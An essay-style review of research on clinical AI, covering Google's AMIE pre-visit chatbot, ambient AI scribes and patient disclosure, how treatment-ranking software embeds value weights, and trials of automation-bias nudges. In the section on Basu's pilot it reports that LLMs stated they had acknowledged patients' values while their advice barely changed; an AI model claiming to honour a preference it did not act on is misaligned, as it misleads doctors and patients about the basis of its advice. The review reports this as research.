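*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about what doctors and patients thought of such interviews. It describes an American test of Google's medical chatbot AMIE at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. One hundred adults with non-emergency complaints typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE gave each patient a list of possible diagnoses to discuss, and the researchers sent a summary and the full transcript to the clinician who would see the patient.

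Another physician watched each chat live over a video call, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress. No supervisor had to stop a chat, but they stepped in with remarks in three cases, once because AMIE had placed a patient's past operation in the future. After every chat, the supervisor also talked with the patient to clear up confusion and correct errors. The study therefore supports the safety of a chatbot with a doctor watching, but a busy clinic would not want to use it that way. The study also excluded pregnant patients and those seeking help with mental health.

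Every patient used AMIE, so the researchers could not tell whether it made visits shorter, longer or better. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in Google's account of the study, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, that without controlled comparisons the study cannot support numerical claims about AMIE's benefit over the clinic's usual routine.

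Of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, 88 eventually received a diagnosis that AMIE had listed, or one very close to it. Automation bias could have inflated this figure. In 52 cases the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and the researchers had sent AMIE's list to the clinician who first saw the patient. If that clinician adopted one of AMIE's suggestions, the suggestion would count as correct. AMIE tended to score better in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant, and conditions that clear up without tests may be easier to diagnose.

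In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's report before the visit. Research staff had to email the report because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, so connecting them could fix much of this problem. When the report goes unread, a patient who has already explained her symptoms in detail to AMIE may assume that the doctor knows about them and mention only what has changed.

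In the other 44 surveys, clinicians found AMIE helpful in 75% of cases. In 57%, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit. They may have asked about something they would otherwise have missed, or skipped questions because the summary seemed to answer them.

The researchers then interviewed the ten clinicians who had seen the most patients in the study. These clinicians compared AMIE's summaries to those of a third-year medical student and said visits had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. Patients arrived with a coherent story and clear questions. The clinicians felt they built rapport sooner, had more time for counselling and made decisions more collaboratively.

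The best argument for a pre-visit interview is that a doctor who doesn't have to establish dates and doses can spend those minutes on the choice between treatments. This is plausible, but nobody recorded the visits to check. Verifying a patient's story is also different from asking for it. "So it's been two weeks, with no fever?" invites a patient to say yes, while "What's been going on?" gives her a chance to mention something the chatbot never asked about. The five supervisors who gave interviews praised AMIE's thoroughness but warned that doctors might rely on it too much or anchor on its diagnoses.

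The 20 patients interviewed were mostly positive too. They said AMIE helped them organise their thoughts and its plain language made them feel understood. Some were interviewed before their appointment, so they could not yet say how AMIE had affected it. The researchers had started holding interviews straight after the chat because so many people missed the ones scheduled for after the appointment. In the surveys, fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy.

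Two more people started the study but had to leave it during the chat because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason in the clinic's records. One wanted to talk about a pregnancy-related matter and the other about mental health. The chat revealed why they had come, as a good opening question does, whereas a summary based on the appointment record would have prepared the doctor for the wrong visit. The researchers reported these mismatches only because both topics were grounds for exclusion, so two out of the 114 people who started a chat may be an undercount. Someone booked for a cough who wanted to discuss knee pain, for example, could have stayed in the study unnoticed.

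### What doctors do with their attention when a scribe takes notes

Ambient scribes are meant to free doctors from typing so that they can listen better. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, asked 17 family doctors in the Toronto area whether this had happened. The researchers watched five of them at work and had the other 12 demonstrate how they used their scribes, but most of the findings come from interviews with the doctors.

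Ten of the 17 said they could listen more actively, for example by facing the patient and keeping eye contact. Two said they noticed more body language, such as rapid breathing or a sudden change of mood. Eleven let patients move more freely between topics because they trusted the scribe to organise the problems afterwards. For example, a patient can go from headaches to sleep to a quarrel at work without waiting for the doctor to finish typing.

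Some doctors also began describing their examinations aloud for the scribe, so patients heard reasoning they would otherwise have missed. But some findings are not suitable to say aloud. After feeling a lump, one doctor told the patient that it needed further tests, and only later wrote in the note that the mass was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. Others found themselves talking partly to the software. When a patient pointed and said it hurt "here", one doctor replied, "Oh, right there on your medial left knee."

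The scribe freed some of the doctors' attention but also gave them new things to attend to. A doctor at a rural walk-in clinic estimated that explaining the scribe to a new patient and getting consent took two to five minutes of a 10-to-15-minute visit. Doctors who noticed something to correct during the visit had to remember it until the note was ready.

Five of the 17 doctors said they remembered patients less well. AHRQ had warned of this effect, though the evidence here is only the doctors' impressions. One of them had also used typing to check whether they had asked enough questions. If a patient had a fever and a runny nose, a short note would prompt the doctor to think something was missing and ask about it while the patient was still there. A scribe that produces its note after the visit removes that prompt, so the doctor may listen better but still ask less.

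### How patients rate visits with a scribe

Surveys of patients have found much smaller effects than the doctors described to Huang and colleagues, who interviewed no patients. *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience* (Patel, Stout and colleagues, 2026) compared visits with and without a scribe at Emory University, using survey answers from 8,120 patients. The questions covered the clinician's communication, attention and time, the interaction overall, how well patients understood health information, and the quality of the after-visit summary.

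Patients whose clinician used a scribe differed from other patients on only one of the six results. They were slightly more satisfied with the time they had spent with the clinician, with an odds ratio of 1.13 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.26). If 70% of patients without a scribe gave the top rating, this odds ratio would raise the figure to about 72.5%. The difference could be chance, because with six independent questions and the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false positive is about 26%. The paper's conclusion describes the result as an improvement in perceived attention, but its results section reports it under time, and the separate question about attention showed no difference.

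*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, found no change in patient satisfaction. Clinicians who used the scribe often scored slightly higher on listening, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Patients can welcome a tool that helps their doctor without noticing much difference in the visit, and they respond more warmly when asked about scribes directly. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, a survey of 2,202 patients at Stanford in 2025, 70.1% found the scribe helpful and 73.6% wanted their clinician to use one again.

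These comparisons were not randomised, so doctors who chose to use scribes may already have differed from those who did not. A doctor who struggles to listen while typing has more reason to adopt a scribe. If her patients used to give her lower ratings, a real improvement might only bring her level with her colleagues, and the comparison would show no difference. Randomised trials could settle this if they included surveys of patients about their visits. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* cites randomised and quasi-experimental studies for gains in efficiency and paperwork, but faster notes don't necessarily make patients feel better heard.

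The surveys show little sign that scribes harm the experience of an average visit, but an average can hide harm in visits where a patient has something difficult to say.

### What patients say they would hold back

Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone Health who said they had already had visits with a scribe. Three-quarters were comfortable with their doctor using one. For a routine physical examination, 63.1% said it would not change their behaviour. But many said they would censor themselves on sensitive subjects:

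| Subject | Patients who would censor what they said |
|---|---|
| Mental health | 35.0% |
| Sexual health | 40.8% |
| Illicit activity | 51.5% |

The reasons had more to do with who else might learn what patients said than with the doctor. Most patients (59.2%) did not want the scribe's vendor to have their data, and 77.7% wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. One patient feared that somebody could use information about women's health against her in the current political climate.

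The percentages reflect what people said they would do, partly in response to invented scenarios, so they don't measure how many patients actually hold something back. The patients came from a commercial research platform, and more than 80% had a college degree. Patients also keep secrets from doctors who take notes by hand, and the survey cannot show how much more they withhold when they are recorded.

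Seven of the 17 doctors in Huang's study described patients who seemed to reconsider what they would disclose. One patient asked for the scribe to be off during a sensitive discussion, even though the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor thought the patient didn't want "somebody else to formulate an opinion" about him.

Patients are asked for consent, but many may find it hard to refuse. When Lawrence and colleagues gave a short explanation of the scribe, 84 of the 103 patients agreed to it. After a longer one that covered its AI features, data storage and the companies involved, only 57 did. In practice, far fewer refuse. Lawrence and colleagues cite a Kaiser Permanente evaluation of more than 2.5 million uses in which fewer than 0.5% of patients declined. Some of the gap may exist because people trust their own doctor more than a description in a survey. Some may also be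 due to politeness. One physician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Patients who feel unable to refuse can still limit what they tell the doctor during the visit.

Clinicians sometimes record consultations without asking the patient. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, only two of eight clinicians said they had asked for permission to record. The patients were actors, which may have made the clinicians more casual about asking, but the actors thought real patients would want to know where the information was going. One had played a woman who worried about what her in-laws would say if they learned she had seen a psychiatrist.

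If a patient doesn't mention his drinking because he is being recorded, a reviewer won't be able to tell, since the recording, the transcript and the note will all match. The doctor's only clue may be a hesitation, which she is more likely to notice if she isn't typing. An AI scribe could therefore make a patient less willing to talk and the doctor better at noticing his reluctance in the same visit.

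Chatbot interviews may instead lead some people to disclose more. Brodeur and colleagues cite studies in which patients trusted a chatbot partly because it didn't judge them, and were drawn to it for sensitive matters. A person might type something about her sex life that she would not say aloud. Whether she does probably depends on who she thinks will read it, and many of the AMIE patients were unsure about confidentiality.

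### More symptoms in the notes, fewer treatments

*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro et al., 2026) raises a different concern, that scribes may record a problem that the doctor then does less about. Castro and colleagues examined 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in the Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's hospital systems. They matched four groups of visits by patients' social and medical characteristics: visits with an AI scribe, visits with a human scribe, visits in the same period without a scribe, and visits from before the hospitals introduced AI scribes.

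The researchers used GPT-4o to estimate how much information each note contained about symptoms in six areas, including mood, thinking and social functioning. Notes from AI scribes scored higher in all six. But doctors who used AI scribes were less likely to make a new psychiatric diagnosis, prescribe an antidepressant or refer the patient for mental health care. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* (2026), doctors took at least one of these steps in 14% of visits with an AI scribe and 17% of visits without one. Over the 5,076 visits with an AI scribe, a difference of three percentage points amounts to about 150 visits.

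After adjusting for other differences, Castro and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95) for visits with an AI scribe compared with unscribed visits in the same period. For human scribes it was 0.97 (0.85 to 1.11), which is compatible with no difference. Human scribes also spare the doctor from typing, so that alone doesn't seem to explain the result for AI scribes.

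The researchers suggest that automating the notes may make clinicians more passive, much as pilots lost some of their skill once they had autopilot. If so, this would differ from the errors in the vignette trials. Five of the six products that Huang's doctors used produced their notes only after the visit, when the doctor had already made most of her decisions, so the notes could not have misled her while she was talking to the patient. A more likely mechanism is the one Huang's doctor described, in which writing a symptom down makes the doctor stop and think about it. A doctor who leaves "sleeping badly, no interest in anything" to the scribe may move on to blood pressure without asking the further question that typing those words might have prompted.

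Neither study tests this mechanism, and another possible explanation is how doctors choose when to use a scribe. Some doctors in Huang's study did not mention the scribe when they expected a sensitive appointment, and some clinicians in Lawrence's study used a "gut feeling" to avoid it with patients who might object. If doctors in Massachusetts did the same, visits about depression would more often be in the group without a scribe. The AI group would then have fewer diagnoses and prescriptions even if scribes had no effect on decisions. Matching patients by age, sex and medical history would not fully correct for this, because the choice depends on what the doctor expects to happen during the appointment.

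Suppose 1,000 patients have check-ups, and doctors provide psychiatric care to the 170 who need it. The doctors use a scribe for half of the other 830 patients but for only 40% of the 170. The scribe group then contains 415 + 68 = 483 patients, of whom 14% receive psychiatric care. Of the 517 patients seen without a scribe, 20% receive it. The scribe appears to reduce treatment by nearly a third, although every patient received the right care.

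A simpler explanation for the increase in recorded symptoms may be that a scribe can write down a passing remark about tiredness that a doctor would have judged too minor to include. The patients may have been no sicker than those in the other groups, and their doctors just as attentive. In that case, the findings of more symptoms and less treatment have separate explanations, and the apparent contrast between them is misleading.

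Fewer treatments are not necessarily worse for patients. Only 5% of the patients had questionnaire scores that indicated moderate or severe depression, but 14% to 17% received a diagnosis, prescription or referral. Some of those patients may have had low scores because treatment was working, but others may not have needed any. The study did not measure whether patients got better. A trial that randomly assigned scribes to visits would prevent doctors from choosing the easier visits, and following the patients for several months would show whether receiving fewer treatments affected their health.

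### Where the saved time goes

Of these tools, the pre-visit interview has the clearest evidence of shortening the conversation with the doctor. An AI scribe leaves the conversation in place and may let the doctor pay more attention to it, though patients have barely noticed a difference so far. Both effects depend on how the clinic uses the time it saves.

In the PreA trial, participating doctors saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside the trial. The researchers matched these doctors rather than randomising them, and faster doctors may have been keener to join. But the figures suggest that much of the saved time went to additional patients. In an overcrowded hospital that may be the right choice, since more people see a specialist. It also means that the chatbot did not give each patient the longer discussion of treatment that the Boston clinicians described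 as a benefit.

Neither chatbot study measured how many concerns patients raised with the doctor or whether their treatment matched what they wanted. PreA's reports included treatment recommendations, but their listed contents had no section for the patient's own goals. Researchers could learn much more by recording consultations with and without an AI interview and comparing the questions doctors asked. They would have to account for the fact that some patients may say less when they know they are being recorded.

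## How patient preferences drop out of the decision

A treatment recommendation can be medically accurate and still be wrong for the patient. Ranking two treatments means deciding how much each outcome counts, for instance whether a few more months of life justify weeks of nausea. A doctor and patient can work this out together, but software that ranks treatments already contains an answer from its makers or its training data. If the summary of the patient's story leaves out what she wants, the doctor has little reason to question that answer.

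### One summary, two right choices

In an invented example, two 74-year-old women, Ruth and Helen, are deciding whether to take an anticoagulant, or blood thinner. Their identical AI summaries list atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure, with no previous stroke or major bleed. If 1,000 women like them took the drug for a year, they would have 25 fewer strokes and 15 more major bleeds.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke. If a patient considers a bleed w times as bad, the drug's net benefit to her is

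2.5 − 1.5w,

measured in percentage points of stroke risk. The benefit is positive as long as w is below 2.5 / 1.5, or 1.67.

Ruth nursed her husband after a stroke took away his speech, and she dreads a stroke far more than a bleed. Helen lives alone and is terrified of bleeding with nobody there to help.

| | Ruth | Helen |
|---|---|---|
| How bad a bleed is compared with a stroke (w) | 0.5 | 2 |
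| Net benefit of the drug | 2.5 − 0.75 = +1.75 | 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5 |
| Better choice | Take it | Decline it |

Software that counts a stroke and a bleed as equally bad would recommend the drug to both women. Using equal weights is still a choice, because it sets w to 1. If 300 of every 1,000 patients like these had a w above 1.67, the software would give those 300 the wrong advice even if all its risk estimates were correct.

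Helen's answer may also change. A doctor who asked about it might learn that she greatly overestimates how common bleeds are, which the doctor could correct, or that an emergency alarm would ease her fear, which the doctor could help arrange. If Helen understands the risk, has the alarm and still minds a bleed twice as much, declining the drug is the right choice for her.

*Owning Decisions*, a paper on responsibility for AI-assisted decisions, separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about how to weigh them. If Helen's summary omitted an old stomach ulcer and her bleeding risk would really rise by 3 points, the break-even w would fall to 0.83. A careful reader could catch that factual error by checking her chart, but her fear of bleeding while alone may not be recorded in any chart. The small models in the JMIR study left most such personal content out of their summaries, even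 though the consultations were about this same drug decision.

### Weights chosen in advance

In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) argued against built-in weights through the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that used clinical details from a cancer patient's record to sort possible treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. By her account, the system ranked treatments to maximize length of life, so a patient who would give up some months to avoid more chemotherapy got the same list as one who would accept almost any side effect to live longer.

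She also objected that the list hid the judgement. A doctor and patient looking at a ranked list may think the computer has worked out the right answer and not notice that the ranking depends on a goal.

McDougall argued that the patient's values should drive the ranking of treatments from the start. A defender of Watson could say that the patient's wishes come in later, when the doctor discusses the list with her, but McDougall thought a patient who can only react to a finished list has a smaller part in the decision. She called for "value-flexible" systems that rank treatments by each patient's goals, and thought they could improve on ordinary practice, since many doctors don't ask about goals.

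Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, revisited the dispute that followed between McDougall and the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. One objection to McDougall's argument is that a ranking is only advice, and the doctor and patient still make the decision. That is true, but it answers her argument only if doctors can set the advice aside. The experiments with mammograms and written cases suggest that they often can't. The errors in those experiments concerned facts or diagnoses, though, so the results don't show how doctors respond to advice with the wrong weights.

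Another objection is that machine learning could make medicine more personal by drawing on much more data. More data about women like Helen could improve the estimates of 2.5 and 1.5 points, but it would not reveal her w unless it included evidence of what she cares about.

Value-flexible systems have their own problem, which *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* illustrates with a patient called Alice. She prefers a longer life to comfort, but only because she hopes to live until her granddaughter is born. If chemotherapy would give her two more months and the birth is four months away, she might prefer to spend her remaining time in comfort. Even if a system's goal of maximising years of life seems to match hers, her doctor needs to know its reasons and discuss them with her before deciding whether to follow it.

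*Ethics of AI in Medicine* is more hopeful. Anyone who evaluates an AI system has to say what counts as good performance, which exposes values that doctors usually leave unspoken. A doctor who saw a terrible bleed last month may apply a w of 3 to all her patients without realising it, whereas a programmer has to type a number that others can read and challenge. This works for software with an explicit formula, but an LLM has no line of code that sets w, so researchers have to infer its priorities from its choices.

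### Judgements hidden in a cut-off

Software that gives a yes-or-no answer also contains weights. In breast screening, a program might estimate the probability of cancer from the image and recommend a recall above some cut-off. Let M be the harm of missing a cancer and F the harm of recalling a healthy woman. A recall is worthwhile if the probability p satisfies

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

so the cut-off should be F / (F + M).

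In an invented example, a woman who considers a missed cancer 49 times as bad as a needless recall should want a recall if her probability of cancer is above 2%. A woman who considers it only nine times as bad should want one above 10%. If the program estimates 4% for both, the first should want a recall and the second should not, so no single cut-off suits them both. The program could instead show the probability and leave the decision to each woman and her doctor, or it could adjust the cut-off based on her answers to questions sent beforehand.

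Both alternatives have difficulties. People's answers can depend on how a question is worded, and many have never heard of overdiagnosis (finding a cancer that would never have caused harm). Some women will have no preference. An estimate of 4% may also seem more precise than the data support. These are good reasons to have a standard cut-off for women who don't want to choose, but they don't justify hiding it from women who do.

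A word or two in a written summary can conceal a cut-off. A doctor who reads "High stroke risk, anticoagulation indicated" learns that a person or a model has already weighed the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed. A summary that gave the two risks as numbers would leave that comparison to Ruth and Helen.

### Advice the doctor can't explain

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, assume that AI systems will eventually be more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than doctors. Doctors should then follow these systems for the same reason a general practitioner follows a specialist's reading of a scan. But the best systems may be black boxes that no doctor can meaningfully understand. Patient-centred medicine asks the doctor and patient to share information and deliberate together, and a doctor who doesn't know why the system prefers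 one treatment can't do that properly. Following the system to meet her duty to be accurate would therefore put her in breach of her duty to involve the patient.

They anticipate the reply that ordinary medicine is often opaque too, and argue that AI differs from it in many cases. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, answers the worry by making rigorous validation of the model a large part of the explanation that doctors and patients need. Validation could reassure Helen that the 2.5 and 1.5 points are right, but she would still need someone to tell her that the recommendation depends on how she regards a bleed. A doctor can explain that without understanding the model's internal calculations.

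The argument also assumes that doctors will defer to a better system. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a randomised trial in which emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen apparently did not. Software analysed their calls and alerted them to likely cardiac arrests. It detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but the alerts did not significantly increase the number that dispatchers recognised. Nobody has studied why. Hildt suggests that the lack of explanations and the many false alarms may have contributed.

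LLMs change the problem because they produce reasons as readily as recommendations. A model's explanation of its advice for Helen could include three clear paragraphs about stroke prevention without mentioning that a patient might reasonably refuse. Her doctor could then tell her a lot about the recommendation without addressing the judgement that matters most to her.

### What doctors missed before AI

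Doctors can overlook a patient's circumstances even without software. Saul Weiner, Alan Schwartz and colleagues showed this by sending actors posing as patients to internists who did not know which patients were actors. According to Moyer (2010) in American Medical News, the actors made 399 visits to 111 internists in Chicago and Milwaukee between April 2007 and April 2009. Their scripts included hints about the patients' medical problems and lives.

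The researchers looked for contextual errors, in which a plan of care fails because the doctor overlooked something about the patient's situation. PSNet (2011), AHRQ's patient safety site, lists behaviour, money, access to care and support from other people among the things doctors can overlook. For example, a woman with diabetes might mention that she has started working nights. Raising her insulin dose could be correct for her blood sugar but dangerous if she now skips meals, so the doctor has to follow up the remark to find out whether she does.

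The blog post *Contextual and biomedical errors in medicine* (2010), which quotes the paper, reports that the doctors followed up 63% of the medical hints but only 51% of the contextual ones. Even without AI, they missed about half of patients' hints about their lives, so any harm from AI summaries has to be measured against that baseline.

Missing a hint about a patient's circumstances, such as night shifts, can make a plan fail, while missing a preference, such as a fear of surgery, can lead to a successful operation that the patient didn't want. Clinicians usually discover both by asking. An ambient scribe might record a remark about night shifts more reliably than a tired doctor would, but that remark alone would not reveal whether the patient was skipping meals.

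Using actors also made it possible to measure which errors a review of the records alone would reveal. As the follow-up study *Uncharted territory* explains, the researchers knew what each visit should have led to and had the doctors' notes. Most hospitals have only the notes. If a doctor never asked about night shifts, her note will probably describe a sensible adjustment of insulin and give no sign of the missed question.

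### Whether models adjust their advice

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, measured the values implicit in LLMs' advice by having them choose between two medically reasonable options in each of 50 cases. An LLM drafted the cases, and physicians reviewed 110 and rejected 60. In one case, the choice is whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will or let him go. Twelve LLMs answered every case ten times, and 25 US-based physicians answered each case once.

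The physicians often disagreed, with no more than 70% choosing the same option in 24 of the 50 cases. Each model seldom varied its own recommendation. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases, and the models were no less consistent when the physicians were divided.

The researchers then estimated how much weight each model and physician gave to four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). For each case they scored how much more the first option favoured each value than the second did, from −2 to +2. They then fitted the equation

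log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J,

in which each Δ is one of those scores and each w is the weight to be estimated. A model that repeatedly gives up justice for the sake of autonomy ends up with a larger w_A. These weights do the same job as Helen's w, although they concern general principles instead of strokes and bleeds.

Ten of the 12 models had significantly uneven weights. Most fell within the physicians' range, so an individual model's priorities need not be unusual. But the scores behind the weights are uncertain, because when physicians later labelled the cases independently, they agreed with the original labels only 70% of the time. The finding about consistency doesn't depend on the labels.

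Consistency by itself isn't a fault, and a single physician might also give the same answer ten times, but across many patients, relying on one model differs from relying on many physicians. In the median case the physicians split about 18 to 7, so patients who saw one of them at random would hear the less popular recommendation 28% of the time. A clinic that relied on a single model would give nearly everyone the same recommendation. A second opinion might not help if the colleague used the same model.

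Chandak and colleagues report that the models' recommendations, though consistent, did respond to substantive changes in the details that bear on these values. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) measured how much advice changes when a patient states a preference. The small pilot used four LLMs and two patients, one with cancer and one with chest discomfort. Basu added a statement to each patient's description, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life, and compared the resulting advice with the advice for the same patient with no stated preference. The models also rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5.

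| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Mean shift, as a share of the 4-point range | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 27% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 18% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 16% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 13% | 62.5% |

All four models reported in every case that they had acknowledged the patient's values, but their advice moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. (Basu's text gives this as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but out of the 4 points possible on his index, it is 13% to 27%.) So a doctor who reads "given your preference for quality of life" at the top of a recommendation can't assume that the preference affected it. Instructing GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering didn't help, and the average shift became slightly smaller.

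The low figures partly reflect the scale. A model that starts at 2 can move only one point towards gentler treatment, or 25% of the range, however much weight it gives to the patient's wishes. DeepSeek-R1 started in the middle, where it could move further towards gentler treatment, and had the largest shifts. A small shift may also be correct when a patient has only one sensible option. Because the models rated their own advice, a real change in treatment might not have shown up in the ratings. The pilot had only two patients and one answer per condition, so it is better evidence that models can mention a preference without acting on it than of how often they do.

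Basu also cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which an LLM weighed risks and benefits differently depending on which interested party's perspective the prompt told it to take. The weighting can therefore come from instructions that a hospital or vendor writes and that neither the doctor nor the patient usually sees.

### Whether AI changes shared decisions

A better prediction might prompt doctors to ask patients what they want. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the Charité hospital in Berlin with 76 patients whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. If the kidney failed, they would have to choose between types of dialysis, another transplant and palliative care, and the best choice would depend heavily on how they wanted to live. For 36 of the patients, doctors could see a machine-learning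 estimate of the risk that the kidney would fail within a year.

The model predicted kidney failure well, but similar shares of patients in the two groups recalled discussing what to do if the kidney failed (39% in the AI group and 40% in the control group). The trial was too small to rule out an important effect in either direction. If the control group's rate is held at 40%, the confidence interval corresponds to a rate of about 18% to 64% in the AI group.

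The trial was also a weak test because most of the doctors rarely used the estimate. One reported always using it, and the rest reported using it in 30% of visits or fewer. Some saw no immediate use for it, and others had no time. The trial therefore provides little evidence about doctors who rely on AI too much, but it shows that putting an accurate number in the record doesn't ensure a conversation about preferences.

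The researchers also gave patients CollaboRATE, a questionnaire about shared decision making, and found no difference. *Unravelling complex relationships between health literacy and shared decision-making* describes its three questions, which patients answer from 0 to 9: how well staff explained the health problem, how much they listened to the patient's preferences, and how well they included those preferences in deciding what to do next. Patients tend to give high scores, which leaves little room for improvement. The average in Berlin was already 7.83 at the start.

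Such questionnaires have the same limitation as the communication ratings in the PreA trial. Helen may give a friendly doctor top marks for listening without realising that she had a choice. In *Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessment of the Roter Interaction Analysis System*, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2012) raised a similar doubt about measures of patient-centred communication in general. They noted that good communication had shown little connection with better health, and that poor measurement might be one reason.

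In *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) analysed 21 research papers, reviews, laws and guidelines, and found that only a minority directly measured the quality of the shared decision. The sources more often assessed accuracy, ease of use, workload or people's opinions.

### Measured and inferred links

The claim that AI summaries cause doctors to neglect preferences depends on several steps, and researchers have measured only some of them.

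| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Doctors overlook patients' circumstances without AI | Measured with actors |
| AI summaries leave out personal content | Measured in the JMIR study, with small models |
| LLM advice reflects particular values | Measured by Chandak and colleagues, in written cases |
| LLM advice responds only partly to stated preferences | Measured by Basu, in a pilot with two patients |
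| Doctors follow machine advice that is factually wrong | Measured in several experiments |
| Doctors follow machine advice that is accurate but doesn't suit the patient | Inferred |
| Doctors ask less about preferences when they have an AI summary | Inferred |
| Patients receive treatment they would not have chosen | Inferred |

The last three steps are plausible, but the experiments on mammograms, X-rays, tissue images and diagnostic questions can't establish them. They all scored clinicians against a correct answer, and none measured whether a decision matched a patient's preferences. In a similar experiment about Ruth and Helen, "take the drug" would probably be the correct answer for both, so a doctor who prescribed it to Helen without asking her anything would be scored as correct.

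Researchers could measure the missing outcome by training some actors to play Ruth and others to play Helen, who would reveal their feelings about strokes and bleeds only if the doctor asked. Some doctors would see the patient with no summary, some with an accurate AI summary, and some with the same summary plus a recommendation. If doctors with summaries asked about preferences less often than those without, the summary would be the likely cause. If they asked just as often but still prescribed the drug to Helen, the recommendation would be a more likely cause.

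### Predicting what a patient would choose

AI might also help bring preferences back into decisions. Basu mentions a proposal by Brian Earp and colleagues for a personalised patient preference predictor, an AI model that would estimate what a particular patient would want. The idea is most attractive when the patient can't speak, for instance because she is unconscious. Doctors then usually ask her relatives, who may be absent, distressed or mistaken about her wishes. A model that had learned from her own writing and past decisions might give the doctors a better estimate.

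Evidence that such predictions work in practice is limited. Di Palma and colleagues describe a review of 67 studies of AI systems that measure or predict patients' values. Many of the systems performed well technically, but most were still theoretical or early prototypes, and few researchers had tested them in new settings. The data did not always represent the patients who might need the predictions. Because unconscious patients can't say whether a prediction is right, researchers have to test the systems on people who can, and the results may not apply to unconscious patients.

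Di Palma and colleagues argue that when patients can speak, a prediction must not replace asking them. A predicted preference in the record may look like something the patient said, and a doctor who sees "prefers to avoid intensive treatment" may not check where it came from. *AI knows best?*, a commentary on preference prediction, warns in its title of "the traps of paternalism". A system that predicts what a patient would want could take the decision away from her, just as a paternalistic doctor might.

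Some patients, such as the woman with the worn knee, may settle on a preference only while discussing the options. Basu quotes a warning from Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that LLMs could interfere with this process by "subtly steering patients toward certain value hierarchies". A chatbot that asks about preferences instead of predicting them could do the same, since patients can take its questions as a guide to which concerns are worth having. A doctor's questions can also steer patients, but one widely used chatbot would steer everyone in the same direction.

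Overall accuracy can also make a predictor look more useful than it is. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 patients would take the blood thinner if they understood the risks, and 300 would decline it. A predictor that is right about 95% of the first group and 45% of the second is right for 800 patients, or 80%. Giving everyone the drug would suit only 700. But the record would wrongly list 165 of the 300 who would decline as wanting the drug. A doctor could find this out by asking them, if they are awake and able to talk.

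## What helps clinicians check the machine and ask the patient

A doctor can correct a wrong preference in the record by asking the patient, and a wrong dose by checking the chart. Both take time, and she first needs a reason to doubt what she has read. Researchers have run randomised trials of showing warning signals beside AI advice, and of asking doctors for their own opinion before they see the AI's. Remedies that involve the patient, such as reading the summary aloud so the patient can correct it, are mostly still proposals.

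### Warning signals

A warning signal indicates how far a doctor should trust each piece of advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial of planted ChatGPT errors. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six patients from written vignettes. They could choose to open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors.

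The control group saw only the recommendations. For the other physicians, the researchers added two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, shown as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. In the plan published on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which lists registered trials, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if all three models gave 100%.

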